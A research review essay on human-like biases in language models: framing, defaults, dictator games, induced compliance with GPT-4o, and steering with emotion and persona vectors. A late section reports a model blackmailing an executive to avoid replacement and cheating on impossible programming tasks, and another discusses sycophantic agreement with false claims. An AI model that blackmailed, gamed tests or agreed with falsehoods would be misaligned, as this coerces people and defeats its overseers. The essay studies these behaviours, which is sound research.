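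Two further experiments could narrow this down. In the first, the record of earlier meetings would show a group that admired dissenters and mocked those who followed the crowd. A model that agrees merely because the vote is public should still agree, while one that responds to what would earn approval should dissent in public and conform more in secret. The second experiment would remove the human scene, with no name, colleagues or meeting, and tell the model only that other programs will log its output. That prompt doesn't call for a character who fears embarrassment, so if the model still conformed more when its output was visible, the tendency would be hard to attribute to the scene.

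## Framing, defaults and other nudges

A choice can shift without anyone expressing a view about it. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

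Both groups faced the same programmes, because if 400 of the 600 die, 200 live. Yet most people took the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. This is the standard example of a framing effect, in which describing the same options differently changes the choice. The share who took the certain option differed by about 50 percentage points between the groups, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses this figure as a human baseline. *CogBias* (2026) cites a review that found framing effects in people to be robust and moderate in size, and two studies that found comparable effects in language models.

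### A problem that models have read about

Training text contains many descriptions of this experiment and its results. A model that gives the same answers as the human subjects may respond to gains and losses as people do, or it may be repeating the published results. A model that answers consistently across framings may also be repeating what a textbook recommends. So neither a framing effect nor its absence reveals much about a model that has learned the experiment from its training text.

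To get around this, Bose varied two features. The prompt either named the psychological effect or presented the question as a routine task, and the question was either the disease problem or an invented, non-medical one with the same structure. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B answered each version about 160 times. When the prompt did not name the effect, the share of answers choosing the certain option differed by only 2 percentage points between the two descriptions, for both problems. Naming the effect raised the difference to 62 points for the disease problem and 79 for the invented one.

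If the model had only remembered the published percentages, the effect should have been larger for the disease problem. It may instead have learned the general pattern, in which subjects avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, and reproduced that pattern when the prompt cued it. That would fit the role-play view, since the label indicates which character to play. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the effect seen with the label, so the model favoured the gamble when the outcomes were framed as gains. Naming the experiment also raised the same model's conformity in a version of Asch's line test from 0% to 83%, but hardly affected two Llama models.

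The result without the label is less conclusive than it looks, because the model took the certain option almost every time under both descriptions. Its preference for certainty may have been too strong for wording to overturn. A fairer test would improve the gamble until the model sometimes chose it, and then change the description. Bose also used only one model and one problem of each kind. Wording had a very large effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), where a rewording that the study treats as logically equivalent raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%.

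### Agents in an online shop

A nudge steers choices through how options are presented, without removing any or significantly changing incentives. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested two nudges on agents that operate a web browser. They adapted an experiment by Ingendahl and colleagues (2021) in which people used a simulated online grocery store.

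A user planning a meal for friends asked the agent to select the product it preferred from two options in each of six categories, from tomatoes to pasta. In the control condition, the shop displayed both products neutrally. In the default condition, the shop had already selected one, but the agent could change the selection. In the social condition, the shop labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction rate in its category.

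The researchers ran six models with reasoning either off or set high, and put 100 agents in each combination of model, reasoning setting and condition. That made 3,600 agents and 21,600 choices. Half the nudged agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half on the other, so any difference in the products' own appeal cancelled out. If a nudge had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

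In the control condition the figure was indeed about 50%. With reasoning off, it rose to an estimated 92% for defaults and 96% for the social label. Averaged over both reasoning settings, the default multiplied the odds of choosing the nudged product by 8.7 and the social label multiplied them by 37.2. High reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the default (odds ratio 0.51), lowering the share to 86%. It multiplied the odds of following the social label by 1.71, but because that share was already 96%, this added only about two choices in every hundred.

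| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Social label, no reasoning | Social label, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | nearly 100% |

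(The social figures for the two Gemini models follow from the study's published coefficients.)

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning weakened defaults mainly in the flagship models and strengthened social cues mainly in the smaller ones. They had not predicted this pattern and call it tentative. The table supports this caution, since Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the study counts as a flagship, accounts for most of the weakening, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. The flagships also could hardly follow the social label more often, because they already followed it at least 98% of the time.

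A simple model can estimate how often agents left the shop's selection alone. Suppose an agent does so with probability *q* and otherwise chooses on the merits, picking the preselected product half the time. The share who end up with that product is then *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. A share of 92% implies that agents left 84% of selections alone, and 86% implies 72%. Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning ended up with the preselected product at the rate expected by chance, as if it ignored the selection. Some of the others may have treated a category that already contained a product as finished.

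In the original experiment, both nudges worked on people too. People who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to keep the default, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people, but they don't quantify the difference. They also warn that turning on a model's reasoning is different from comparing people with different temperaments.

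The comparison also calls for caution because some shoppers distrust labels and others always buy the same coffee, which lowers the average effect of a label on a group of shoppers. A hundred agents that run on one model are all samples of the same dispositions. A model that follows a label every time may therefore be no more suggestible than the many individual shoppers who would also follow it every time.

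It is also unclear whether the agents chose badly. The user had expressed no preference between the products, and a satisfaction rating is evidence of quality, so choosing the best-rated product could serve the user well. One might expect reasoning to make an agent rely more on a rating and less on a preselection, which carries less information, and the averages moved that way. Halimeh and colleagues instead explain the pattern with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind that defaults exploit and a slower, reflective kind that takes in social information. Both explanations fit the results. To show that a nudge harms the user, the experiment would need a user who asked for something specific, such as the cheapest pasta, and a nudge towards a different product.

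They also cite a study by Bösch (2025) in which a decoy influenced what such agents bought. A decoy is an extra option, clearly worse than one of the others, that makes that one look better. Its effect is harder to defend as good shopping, because a decoy gives no direct information about how the other options compare with each other.

### Sharing a pot of money

With groceries, a researcher can only count how often the agent follows the nudge, but in games about money, economists can write the preference as an equation and check whether a new description of the game changes it. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play a version of the dictator game. The first player offers the second a share of a pot. If the second refuses, the first keeps everything, so a first player who cares only about money should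 offer nothing.

The researchers fitted the models' offers to a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. In the usual notation, which *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) sets out, a player who receives *x* while the other receives *y* has the utility

*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *α* measures aversion to being behind and *β* aversion to being ahead. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which fitted the same function to earlier models, calls them envy and guilt. (Cook and colleagues use the letters the other way round.)

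Let the pot be 1 and the offer *p*. For offers up to one half, the first player is ahead by 1 − 2*p*, so

*U* = (1 − *p*) − *β*(1 − 2*p*) = (1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*p*

Utility rises with the offer only if 2*β* − 1 is positive, that is, if *β* is above one half. Beyond an equal split, a larger offer costs money and also puts the player behind, so utility always falls. The best offer is an equal split when *β* is above one half and nothing when it is below. With a pot of $100, an equal split is worth 50 whatever *β* is, while keeping everything is worth 100 − 60 = 40 when *β* = 0.6 and 100 − 40 = 60 when *β* = 0.4.

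Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to nothing. The paper reports its estimates of aversion to being ahead as logarithms. Converted back, they range from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the models and are 0.17 for Maverick. Cook and colleagues cite human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two kinds of inequality aversion, and conclude that most models dislike inequality more than people do.

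That conclusion depends heavily on the equation. A player with *β* above 1 would destroy a dollar of her own just to narrow her lead, and the game doesn't test whether the models would do that. Any *β* above one half makes an equal split the best offer, so the large estimates mainly reflect how tightly the offers cluster around an equal split. The equation also describes people poorly. If *β* were either human average, the best offer would be nothing, but according to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), most people offer between 10% and 50%. People differ, and many make offers that are never the single best choice under this equation.

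Some of the generosity may also come from a mistake. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, a more famous experiment in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. It doesn't matter in the dictator game, where the first player loses nothing if the second refuses. A model's explanation may not give the true cause of its offer, but this one suggests that Phi 4 was recalling published research on the wrong game.

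The offers changed a good deal with the description of the game. Llama 4 Scout recommended an offer of about 1% when it advised the first player, but offered about 45% when it played that role. The two larger Mistral models also offered more when they played than when they advised. Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trading problem. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount on a $100,000 position, and if the buyer refused, the trader would still receive the full value. The payoff structure was the same, but offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered exactly zero.

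This is a framing effect only if nothing relevant changed except the words. In the original prompt, two players must divide a pot, which suggests that both have some claim to it, whereas the currency position belongs to the trader. A person could share a windfall equally and decline to give a bank $50,000 without being inconsistent. Cook and colleagues note that human generosity also falls as the social distance between the players grows. The masked version may therefore show that the models' apparent fairness depends, as fairness normally does, on someone having a claim to fair treatment. The gap between advising and playing is harder to explain this way, since the pot and the players stay the same.

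The researchers also moved the offers by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity. They derived the pattern from pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable". In the ordinary dictator game, steering in one direction moved offers towards zero and steering in the other moved them towards half. Strong steering made even Gemma 3 more generous. Telling the models to answer as one of 60 invented people had much less effect. The choice of person accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in offers, except in Gemma 3, where it accounted for about 65%.

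Changing the description of a problem about patience had less consistent effects across models. Each model received a series of job offers and had to decide when to stop waiting for a better one. Cook and colleagues used its decisions to infer how much it valued a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. They also presented the same problem as the sale of a financial asset. Mistral Small 3.1 valued the later dollar 46 cents more in the job version than in the asset version, while Phi 4 valued it 38 cents less. If both models had taken the same bias from people, it should have shifted their valuations in the same direction.

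### A habit, an inference or mere sensitivity

An agent that keeps buying whatever the shop has preselected may have copied a human habit from its training text. It may also have reasonably inferred that shops preselect what most customers want, or it may react to almost any change on the page, whatever the change means. The neutral control that Halimeh and colleagues used cannot distinguish these explanations, because it removes the cue and its meaning together. Two further versions of the page could distinguish them.

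| What the agent sees | If it copied a human habit | If it infers from the cue | If it is sensitive to any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preselected product | It keeps the product | It keeps the product | Its choices shift |
| A preselected product, and a notice that a computer picked it at random | It keeps the product about as often as people would | Its choices return to 50% | Its choices still shift |
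| A product with a meaningless badge, such as a catalogue number | It reacts no more than people would | Its choices stay at 50% | Its choices shift |

The random notice is the important control for telling a habit from an inference, because it removes the information but leaves the cue in place. Researchers would also have to run it on people, since a habit copied from them should survive the notice only as far as theirs does. The meaningless badge tests whether models respond to a cue regardless of its meaning. All six models moved towards the nudged product, but this consistency does not prove that they were responding to the nudge's meaning, because models also consistently favour the first option, a habit Rozado (2026) also found in models choosing between candidates. Halimeh and colleagues randomised the products' positions, so that habit cannot explain their results, though a badge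 or a ticked box might attract a model in a similar way.

Studies of framing need an equivalent of the badge, such as a paraphrase that keeps the same frame. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) holds the scenario fixed and varies only the sentence that presents the probabilities, so a paraphrase of that sentence would show how much of any difference came from the wording alone. In *FramingQA* (2026), models that answered a question correctly could fail when the same framing was phrased differently, which gives reason to expect that wording alone has some effect.

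In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), answers to technical questions about medical treatments agreed about the direction of the evidence 76.1% of the time in the baseline condition and 71.5% of the time when the framing varied. Framing therefore added less than five percentage points of disagreement, and most of the disagreement was also present in the baseline. Without that comparison, a researcher might attribute all of it to framing. Framing had a larger effect in conversations of several turns.

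Bose's experiment offers some evidence for inference. It tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. On an index where 0 means the number has no effect and 1 means the estimate moves all the way to it, people score about 0.49. On general knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, where the number was the only information available, it scored between 0.90 and 1.01. Bose points out that relying on the only available information is arguably rational. People, by contrast, rely on the number even when they partly know the answer, so questions on which the model has partial information would make a better comparison.

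In another of Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no sunk-cost effect. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue with a failing project if they have already put money into it. In the model, this effect never exceeded 2 points, whether or not the prompt named it. The prompts did make the right answer easy to find, because they stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would cost less. Even so, the result counts against the idea that models absorb human biases wholesale, since training text contains many examples of people who keep putting money into failing projects.

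## Does arguing for a position change a model's later attitude?

Psychologists have long held that people can change their own attitudes by arguing for things they don't believe. In the 1950s Leon Festinger coined the term cognitive dissonance for the discomfort people feel when what they have done conflicts with what they think. They can't undo what they did, so they may change their attitude to remove the conflict.

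Experimenters test this through induced compliance, in which they get people to argue against their own view and then ask for that view again. In such studies, according to *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018), students who received a small payment for an essay tended to move towards what they had written, while those who received a large one did not. A large payment explains why someone wrote the essay, so they have no conflict to resolve between the essay and their own view. An order should also explain it, so dissonance theory predicts that people change their attitudes more when they felt free to refuse.

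### GPT-4o writes about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, a January 2025 preprint, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tried induced compliance on GPT-4o. Their first study had 150 runs in ChatGPT's web interface. The model wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. The researchers told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

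The researchers then announced an unrelated task, asking the model to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point questions about his overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer couldn't affect the next. In pilot runs, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin had drifted between days and accounts, so they always ran the three conditions together, on the same account and day.

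Ratings were higher after positive essays and lower after negative ones. A text predictor may well continue praise with more praise, so this result alone would not be surprising. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect and argue that it should not depend on whether the model chose the essay. Their second study, with 900 runs, therefore added a version that told the model which essay to write.

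| Putin's rating in the second study (preprint figures, in standard deviations) | After an order | After a free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in praise | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Essay on the normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Essay against | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between praise and criticism | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as an effect size, *d* | 3.23 | 4.18 |

About three-quarters of the gap between the model's attitudes after praise and after criticism appeared even when the model had no choice. Choice added the rest almost equally on each side, moving attitudes 0.29 further from the control-essay level after praise and 0.27 further after criticism.

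The model might have written better essays when it had a choice, and better essays might have shifted its attitude more. To check, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays on four measures of quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. The adjustment doesn't account for any differences the ratings missed, such as how personally the writer seems to hold the view.

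Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, because whether an agent chose can matter only if there is a self to which the choice refers. They add that the model most likely mimics people and that nothing in the results suggests consciousness. They called the pattern "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title but changed this to "cognitive dissonance" when they published the study in *PNAS*.

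### Why the effect sizes look enormous

The preprint describes the effects as far larger than any in research on people. That comparison is a mistake, because the effect size is

*d* = (mean after praise − mean after criticism) / *s*

and the spread *s* means something different in the two cases. In a human experiment *s* reflects how much people differ in their opinion of Putin, which is a great deal. In this one it reflects how much a single model's answer varies when researchers ask again.

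The shift in scale points is easier to interpret than *d*. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to praise him than after choosing to criticise him, and his impact on Russia two points higher. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 points for the model's ratings across runs and 1.5 points for people's ratings. The same 1.5-point shift would then give *d* = 3.75 for the model and *d* = 1 for people. Making the model's answers less random would raise its *d* further, even if its ratings shifted by the same amount.

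Because all 900 runs sample one model, we can't tell from the statistics whether the effect would hold for other models or wordings. Harvard Gazette reports successful replications with essays on Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, so the effect isn't limited to essays about Putin.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues reply that everything a model writes depends on its context, so context and selfhood are not competing explanations. The question is why this particular context has this effect. They also object more generally that small changes in a prompt can sway a model whether or not it has a self. This objection applies here because the two prompts Lehr and colleagues used differed in more than the freedom they gave the model. One explained why the researchers needed a certain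 essay, and the other just demanded it.

Random sensitivity to wording would not easily produce the pattern in the table, though, because it would have to raise the ratings after one essay and lower them after the other by nearly the same amount. A wording that made the model give more weight to whichever essay came before the ratings could do this.

Cummins and colleagues also reran the first study through the chat interface, through the programming interface, and as a single block of text with labels for the speakers. Sometimes the model wrote the essay and sometimes the user supplied it. The ratings moved towards the essay in every case. So a model can shift towards a position without having argued for it, and dissonance isn't needed to explain most of the effect. But they never varied choice, so they didn't test what causes the extra third. When a user supplies an essay praising Putin,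 the ratings could also shift either because of the essay itself or because the user seems to admire him and the model defers to her.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, since they had written of mimicry and ruled out claims of sentience. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the commentary's claim about the evidence. Such data would support an analogue of selfhood only if they showed that the model's shift towards an essay's position depends on its having written the essay, or that the effect of choice persists when researchers reword both prompts.

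Cummins and colleagues overreach when they claim that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt gave Gemma advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when this prompt displayed its first answer, and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it. When the prompt displayed the first answer but gave no advice, Gemma never changed it. But when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model, Gemma's final answer differed from it about a third of the time, just as often as when the first answer was hidden.

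Gemma's earlier answer contains no new information about the city, so sticking to it isn't a sensible response to evidence. This behaviour looks like the human tendency to favour an option after choosing it. It might equally come from training text in which speakers rarely contradict themselves from one line to the next, which would also explain why the label matters.

Latitude is a matter of fact, whereas the usual human test measures liking. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. The psychologists Chen and Risen found a statistical error in this design. A person who picks a kettle over a toaster probably liked the kettle slightly more all along, so the gap between her ratings can widen the second time even if choosing changed nothing. Researchers can avoid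 this error with a model by starting from the same first response and either showing the model its choice or hiding it, as Kumaran and colleagues did. Using that method with two tasks that a model likes equally would show whether choosing one makes the model prefer it.

### How prediction alone could respond to choice

A system that only predicts text would probably still respond to whether the model chose its essay, though Lehr and colleagues assume it would not. Under the formula for inferring a character from a reply, which Marks and colleagues applied to post-training, an essay praising Putin is better evidence of the writer's opinion if the writer could have refused. People ordered to praise him will mostly do it whatever they think of him.

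Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of the characters that fit the conversation admire Putin. When ordered to write the essay, admirers and critics both do so 95% of the time, so the chance that the writer is an admirer stays at 20%. When given a choice, admirers write it 90% of the time and critics, who want to be helpful, write it 45% of the time. The chance that the writer is an admirer then rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or 33%. A network that continued the text by weighting the possible writers by these chances would, on average, rate Putin higher after a free choice, even without feeling any conflict.

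The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed something similar for people. In his self-perception theory, which the preprint lists among the possible explanations, people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. If GPT-4o's shift came about this way, the analogy with people might still hold, but with Bem's account rather than Festinger's. On the role-play view, the model would be making the same inference, but about a character.

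Dissonance also doesn't easily explain why essays praising Putin and essays criticizing him moved GPT-4o's ratings almost equally far from the control. Dissonance arises when an essay contradicts its writer's view, and no single view strongly contradicts both praise and criticism. If GPT-4o started out neutral, each essay would conflict with its view only mildly, so an effect this large would be surprising.

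### The human effect is itself in doubt

In 2024 a team led by David Vaidis and Willem Sleegers published the largest test of induced compliance in people, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* explains that most of the laboratories asked students to write in favour of higher tuition fees, which students generally oppose. Some students were instructed to write the essay, and others could decline. Those who wrote it became less hostile to higher fees than students who wrote about something neutral, but those who could have declined changed no more than those who were instructed to write.

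Supporters of the theory doubt that the instruction felt like an order. On average, students in the low-choice group rated their freedom at the midpoint of the scale, which may have been enough to produce dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived freedom in that condition and still counted as support for the theory. A reanalysis by other researchers found that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more, but this may be because students with strong opinions both resist change and feel less free. The team based its design on a 1983 experiment with 10 people in each condition, while the replication analysed an average of 1,274. Choice may still have a small effect, or one that requires a harsher order, but the evidence for the classic effect is much weaker than its prominence in textbooks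 suggests.

The large replication reverses part of the comparison with GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues considered the model's shift after an order the less human part of their result, because earlier studies had seldom found such a shift in people. They took the effect of choice as the sign of human psychology. But the 4,898 people in the replication also shifted under instruction, and choice made no detectable difference. GPT-4o's results are therefore closer to the textbook account of people than to the replication's findings.

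If people don't change their attitudes more when they feel free to choose, a model cannot have learned to do so by copying their behaviour. But it could have learned to from descriptions of the experiments, as with the disease problem. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that cognitive dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way group biases are. But decades of textbooks, articles and lecture notes state that free choice strengthens the effect. According to the preprint, its choice prompt also follows a typical instruction from human experiments, which a model might recognise.

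Bose did not test induced compliance, but found a pattern in Asch's line experiment consistent with a model recalling a particular study. When a prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority on 46.2% of trials with the original lines but on only 3.8% with invented symbols. However, the models Bose tested almost never conformed unless the prompt named the experiment, and Lehr and colleagues do not report naming the experiment in their prompts. Recall may therefore explain the choice effect, but there is no direct evidence for this yet. A model could also infer who would write such an essay without any memory of the literature.

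Later research uses the same terms to study other questions. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), "cognitive dissonance" means a clash between a model's earlier answer and new information. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) builds dissonance, self-consistency and self-perception into simulated people and tests them in the classic experiments. This can show what each theory implies, but not how a model behaves without being given the theory. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), two assistants take sides and try to convince each other, so an assistant that changes its view may be responding to its opponent's arguments rather than its own.

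### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers can insert an essay into a conversation as if the model had written it, which they cannot do with a person. They could place the same essay after an order to write it and after a free choice, so that differences between essays could not explain a difference in ratings. They could also paraphrase each instruction in several ways to test whether rewording alone changes the ratings as much as choice does.

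A choice effect might come from recall of the published experiments. To test this, researchers could ask the model for essays about an invented mayor and present the task as work for a debating club. If the effect comes from recall, it should shrink in this unfamiliar setting and return when the prompt names induced compliance. A stricter test would name induced compliance but state, falsely, that people's attitudes change more when they are ordered to write than when they have a choice. A model that is reproducing the described result should then shift more after an order.

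The remaining comparison is between dissonance and inference about the writer. Suppose a model mildly approves of a policy when researchers ask in fresh conversations, and they then give it an essay that praises the policy warmly. If dissonance explains the change in ratings, freedom to refuse should make no difference, because the essay doesn't contradict the model's view. If the model infers the writer's attitude and treats a freely written essay as better evidence of enthusiasm, its ratings should rise more after a choice than after an order.

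## What measurements inside the model show

If a model writes an essay praising Putin and then rates him higher, its answer looks the same whether it has inferred something about the essay's writer or changed its own view. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by varying the prompt. They can also examine what happens between the prompt and the answer, because they can record every number a network computes and change any of them, which psychologists can't do with a person.

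As a network processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. This list is called an activation. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to patterns in these numbers, which researchers treat as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction, they collect text that has some feature and text that lacks it, then subtract one average activation from the other:

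*w* = (mean activation with the feature) − (mean activation without it)

The product *h* · *w* estimates how strongly the feature is present in a new activation *h*, so *w* is a simple probe. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αw*, where *α* sets the strength.

### From a choice to an internal state

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. They computed each emotion's vector by averaging the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions.

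A vector that separates such stories might only reflect how the model writes them, so the researchers also checked it on different text. In one check, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user's words were just as cheerful.

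Another of their probes failed this step. They had trained it to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt, even when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. Without the check on ordinary documents, its scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the model carries a lasting, hidden mood.

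To connect the emotion vectors with preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between each pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned the 4,032 answers into Elo scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They also measured each emotion vector's activation when the model read about each activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74.

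These correlations show that the model contains the information, but it may not use it to choose. The activities ranged from pleasant to criminal, so almost any feature that distinguished nice activities from nasty ones would have predicted the scores. The model might represent the hostility in a fraud because that helps it process the sentence, and reject the fraud for an unrelated reason.

The researchers therefore added each of 35 emotion vectors to the words that described half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Given a choice between a steered activity and an unsteered one that had been equally attractive, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well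 the vector had predicted preferences before steering. Random damage to the network would not produce that pattern. However, vectors for similar emotions resemble each other, so the 35 results amount to far fewer than 35 independent tests.

Even so, a change in choice after steering may not be a change in preference. The researchers added "hostile" to the description of the activity, which may have made the activity seem nastier. A diner who hears that the soup has gone bad will order something else without liking soup any less. The steering was also strong, at half the typical size of an activation. Steering too strongly can make a model break down, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls "brain damage". In one example from the paper, a model steered towards vegetables lost its sense of what it was and said that fruits and vegetables were good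 for it.

Much weaker steering also changed what the model did, as opposed to what it said it would prefer. In one test, an AI assistant in an invented company learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, used because the released one recognised too readily that it was being tested, blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the typical activation size raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, moving from strong steering against "desperate" to strong steering towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation, so a reader would not have guessed the cause.

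These tests can also mislead if researchers count only one kind of behaviour. Strong steering towards anger reduced blackmail, but largely because the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten.

Adding a state shows what it can do, but not how often it causes the behaviour in ordinary use. Subtracting "desperate" is better evidence of that, although subtracting too much may create an opposite state. To establish that persuasion works through an internal state, researchers would have to show that the persuasive message changes the state, that making the same change by steering has the same effect, and that the message stops working when they hold the state at its earlier level. The emotion experiments did not test this, so they show that internal states can change preferences, but not that persuasion works through them.

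These measurements do help explain where some preferences come from. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with its base model. The two models' preferences among the 64 activities closely matched, except that post-training had made unsafe and misaligned activities less attractive. So most of this ranking was probably in place before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

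Some of the steering results extend to other models. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports that steering changed the emotional tone of sentences written by Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, two models with public weights. A change in tone is a more modest effect than a change in preference, since a writer can adopt a tone for any purpose.

### Persona vectors and the trouble with labels

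In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the same subtraction to character traits. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait and then runs automatically, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can subtract the resulting vector to suppress a trait that further training introduced by accident, or use it only to monitor the trait. Other researchers have since extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and combined them by adding and subtracting.

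When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-descriptions changed but their deference did not. A persona vector could show whether the instruction had shifted agreeableness inside the models or only their questionnaire answers.

But a vector that changes behaviour in the expected way need not correspond to a single trait. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that if a label covers two different behaviours, the difference between the averages will overlap with both. Steering along that difference will then change both behaviours, and "sycophancy" will seem to have a single mechanism.

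### Two kinds of agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether agreeing with a user's false claim has the same internal pattern as agreeing with a true one. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. If the model then agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, ignorance cannot be the reason. They compared this "sycophantic agreement" with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true, and with exaggerated praise of the user.

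In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles, with a similarity of 0.07. Praise had its own direction throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

This bears on whether a user's claim works as evidence for the model. If a false claim had persuaded the model, the model would presumably represent it as it represents a true one. On these easy questions it represents the two differently, which suggests that a model can repeat a user's error while still registering that something is wrong with it. This resembles the behavior of the people in Asch's experiment who repeated the group's answer without believing it. It doesn't show that the model wants approval, because the model might simply treat agreeing as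 part of its job.

However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim in this dataset, so the researchers must have constructed most of the examples of sycophantic agreement. The directions may therefore reflect how a network processes a sycophantic answer more than how it produces one. Vennemeyer and colleagues also leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to dishonesty in general, so the probe could be partly detecting falsehood rather than deference.

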